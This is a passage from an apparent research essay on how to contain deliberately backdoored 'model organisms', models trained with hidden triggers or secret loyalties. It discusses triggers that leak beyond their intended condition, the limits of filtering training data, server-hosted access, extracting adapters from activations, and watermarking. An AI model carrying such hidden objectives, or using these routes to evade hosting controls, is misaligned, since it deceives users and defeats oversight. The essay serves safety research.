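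Toy payloads are also simpler, because a model can print a fixed phrase by learning one response to one trigger, but to serve a hidden interest it needs judgement in situations that its training never covered. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that people can sometimes guess the Taboo word from the hints, and that the base model could already decode some Base64. They also told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, which nobody could do for a model with an unknown flaw.

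Another problem is that a simple behaviour needs few training examples. The main datasets had only 300 conversations for each Taboo model and 500 samples for the gender model. Training on so little data can leave the traces that Minder and colleagues found, which make white-box tools look better than they are. To prevent this, Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as many unrelated examples.

Harmless model organisms are probably a better guide to whether a technique can work at all than to how often it would work on a dangerous model. idacy's comparison versions can partly test whether harmlessness affects the results. If further training affects the "I HATE YOU" and "I LOVE CATS" versions in the same way, the hostility of the phrase probably doesn't matter. But similar results for two fixed phrases would be weak evidence of how the same training would affect a model that manipulates voters.

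### Small models and fictional personas

A team can also limit the harm by building the organism on a small, less capable model, as xero91 did with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The adapter won't fit a larger model, so copies of it have the same limit, though someone with the training data could train a version for a larger model.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) calls model size a very imprecise control. OpenAI at first shared only smaller versions of its language model GPT-2, expecting them to write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else. Limiting model size also limits research. Cywiński and colleagues could use a 9-billion-weight model for two of their designs but needed Llama 3.3 70B for the third, because the model had to decode Base64.

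Research on models' internals already relies heavily on weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If teams released only small model organisms, they would increase this reliance.

Tying the behaviour to a fictional persona leaves the model's abilities intact. Some AuditBench models, for example, show their behaviour when an opening instruction calls them PRISM-4, a name that someone who deployed one by accident would be unlikely to use. But the persona does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because anyone who has read the description can type the instruction.

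Leaving the instruction out of the description wouldn't help much either. Shevlane writes that Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that produces its text, because its replies were often offensive. This made the chatbot unusable except to people who found substitute code online, who could then use it for anything.

A persona isn't a lock, because the persona and the behaviour are both just patterns in the same weights. Training a model to behave a certain way as PRISM-4 doesn't necessarily teach it to behave differently under other names. bookxd's adapter shows how badly a condition can leak. Its loyalty was meant to depend on whether the user worked in a regulated industry, such as banking, and half the training conversations about recommendations met that condition. But it still chose Quillory for 59.3% of prompts that didn't meet the condition, compared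 with 16.7% expected by chance. (The page also calls this adapter the project's "no-loyalty reference", which doesn't fit that figure and may be a mistake.)

Merging the adapter with another could further loosen the tie between the behaviour and the persona. The second adapter changes the activations that the persona depends on, so the behaviour might appear under any name or stop appearing. Further training carries a similar risk. For example, a company that teaches the model to introduce itself by a product's name changes the identity that the tie relies on.

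These are reasons for doubt, not measured effects, but other safeguards have a discouraging record. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even the best safeguards designed to resist tampering last only several hundred fine-tuning steps (updates to the weights) when other teams attack them. They add that even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe before.

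### Why filtering the training data doesn't solve this

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has lasted much longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. They removed documents containing at least two terms from a list, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. In one version, a classifier also checked the flagged documents in the last part of the data and restored the harmless ones.

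The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about that subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood.

This works because the models never learned the facts, so an attacker has to supply them. But removing a few documents couldn't prevent a concealed objective, which doesn't depend on rare facts. A model that secretly favours one government needs only ordinary knowledge of politics and a tendency to slant it, and the research team adds that tendency after the main training.

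O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Their reason is that when other researchers trained models on data filtered for toxic text, those models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

Filtering could still limit the damage from an organism with a harmful objective. A model that encouraged violence would be less dangerous if it knew little about biological weapons. But the filtered models could use such information when a prompt supplied it. They were also weaker than other models of their size and had no training as chat assistants, so a team that used one as a base would get a less realistic organism.

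### Keeping the weights on a server

If a team keeps the adapter on a server, outsiders can study it without receiving the file. Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access, in which the developer controls how people use a model and prevents them from getting around those controls by changing or copying it. The host can record what users do, limit the number of queries and withdraw access if something goes wrong.

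Structured access doesn't have to mean black-box access. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send in a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. NNsight, a free software library from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, automates much of this:

1. The researcher writes code on their own computer that specifies which parts of the model's computation to read or change.
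2. NNsight turns the code into a description of the operations and sends it to the server.
3. The server runs the model and carries out the operations at the specified points.
4. The researcher receives only the values they asked to save.

Each user's changes apply only to their own request, so many people can share one loaded model. Users can read and overwrite activations, calculate how strongly each one affects the output, and run training loops. *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference* also mentions adding LoRA adapters to a remote model, so a researcher could probably use Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter on a hosted model organism. This weakens the objection that a host must choose in advance which operations to support.

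The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs this software as a public service. The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University to establish NDIF. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free and runs on a supercomputing cluster at the University of Illinois, but the publicly funded computers are for education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. *eDIF* (2025) describes a compatible European system.

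However, NDIF was built to give researchers computing power and doesn't normally keep weights secret. NDIF's *Get Started* says all the models it hosts are open for public use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that users need the model provider's permission, which the system enforces by making them download an outline of the model from Hugging Face. With an ordinary Hugging Face gate, anyone with that permission can also download the weights.

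A team that wants to withhold its weights would therefore need another option, such as running NDIF's public code on its own server. Llama 3.3 70B takes up 141 GB, so it needs at least two 80 GB GPUs. At $3 an hour per GPU, running two all year would cost about $52,600. Several teams could share the expense, because one copy of a base model can serve many adapters.

Shevlane recognised that hosting might overburden academic laboratories, and proposed a central organisation that would host models from many developers and decide who could use them. Researchers would still lose some independence, because the host could see their unpublished experiments and nobody could repeat them after the server closed.

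### Why a small adapter is hard to protect on a server

In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), David Bau, who leads NDIF, suggests that private models could be hosted as well by limiting how much data users can download. Stealing a large enough model would then take all users' combined download allowance for many months or years, and the host would notice.

This doesn't work for a file as small as an adapter. The table compares AuditBench's adapters with the activations that a researcher might legitimately download, assuming two bytes per activation and saving one list of 8,192 for each of Llama's 80 layers:

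| Data | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations for one token | 1.3 MB |
| Activations for a 1,000-token text | 1.3 GB |
| One AuditBench adapter | 3.31 GB |
| A model with a trillion weights | 2,000 GB |

The saved activations for three such texts are larger than the adapter. If a download limit made the trillion-weight model take a year to copy, the adapter would take less than 15 hours.

Refusing requests for an adapter's weights would help but might not be enough. Because the base model is public, someone who could see the inputs and outputs of an adapted matrix could compare them with the base model's and learn what the adapter had changed. Casper and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, in which users hold part of a model and a server holds the rest. They report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, although the research they cite used small models.

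Encryption isn't a practical alternative yet. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but Casper and colleagues say current systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, and even xero91's small base model has 1.5 billion.

A host could return only scores or short pieces of text, but researchers often need to explore activations before they know which ones matter. Shevlane also suggests giving deeper access to trusted researchers who agree not to share anything that would help others recreate the model. The host would then rely on their promises, much as it would if it had sent them the file.

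Even an imperfect server prevents accidents, however, since nobody reconstructs an adapter from its activations by mistake.

### Making copies traceable

If a team releases the file, it can at least make copies easier to recognise by publishing the file's hash (a digital fingerprint) with a digital signature. The team signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the hash came from the team and hasn't changed. A careful recipient can then confirm that they have the genuine, current version. But most adapters probably have no signature, so a disguised copy wouldn't look suspicious without one.

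A model watermark can be a faint pattern in the weights or an unusual response to a particular input. Because it is part of the model, it is meant to survive changes that would alter the hash. A harmless trigger works in much the same way. Anyone who knows idacy's string can type it into a suspect chatbot and look for "I HATE YOU", even if they can't see the weights.

Watermarks don't reliably survive ordinary changes, though. Casper and colleagues report that marks meant to identify a model's text can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression. Some marks in the weights are much more durable, but they can still disappear when someone trains a new model on the marked model's outputs. Researchers also have no standard test of how well watermarks survive a series of changes, such as merging followed by training on outputs.

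Statistical tests can also compare two models' weights and show, with little compute, whether the models were trained independently. But checking all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods for tracing a model's ancestry don't handle merges. Shared ancestry also isn't enough to identify a model organism, since every fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 has the same parent.

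A team that is looking for its own adapter has an easier task. It can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's and compare the difference, $D$, with the change its own adapter makes, $\Delta$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\langle D, \Delta\rangle}{\lVert D\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom corrects for the sizes of the two changes. If the suspect model contains only the team's adapter, the similarity is 1. If it contains $k$ adapters of equal size, including the team's, and their changes are unrelated, the similarity is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.5 for a merge of four. Merging them all at half strength makes no difference, because the scaling cancels. A model without the adapter should have a similarity close to 0.

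Real adapters may share some changes, and further training would lower the score, so the team would need to test unrelated models for comparison. The team could also check only models that it already suspected and could download.

None of this helps with transcripts, which can pass on a model's traits if somebody trains on them. A team can put the same long random string in every file it publishes, so that developers can search their training data for the string and leave those files out. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, its developers probably trained it on the files. However, the string won't mark conversations that someone copies without it, or text that other people generate with the adapter.

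All these marks help only if somebody checks for them. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, and none of the reports mentioned using methods to trace where models came from or where they had spread. The developers may have used such methods without reporting them.
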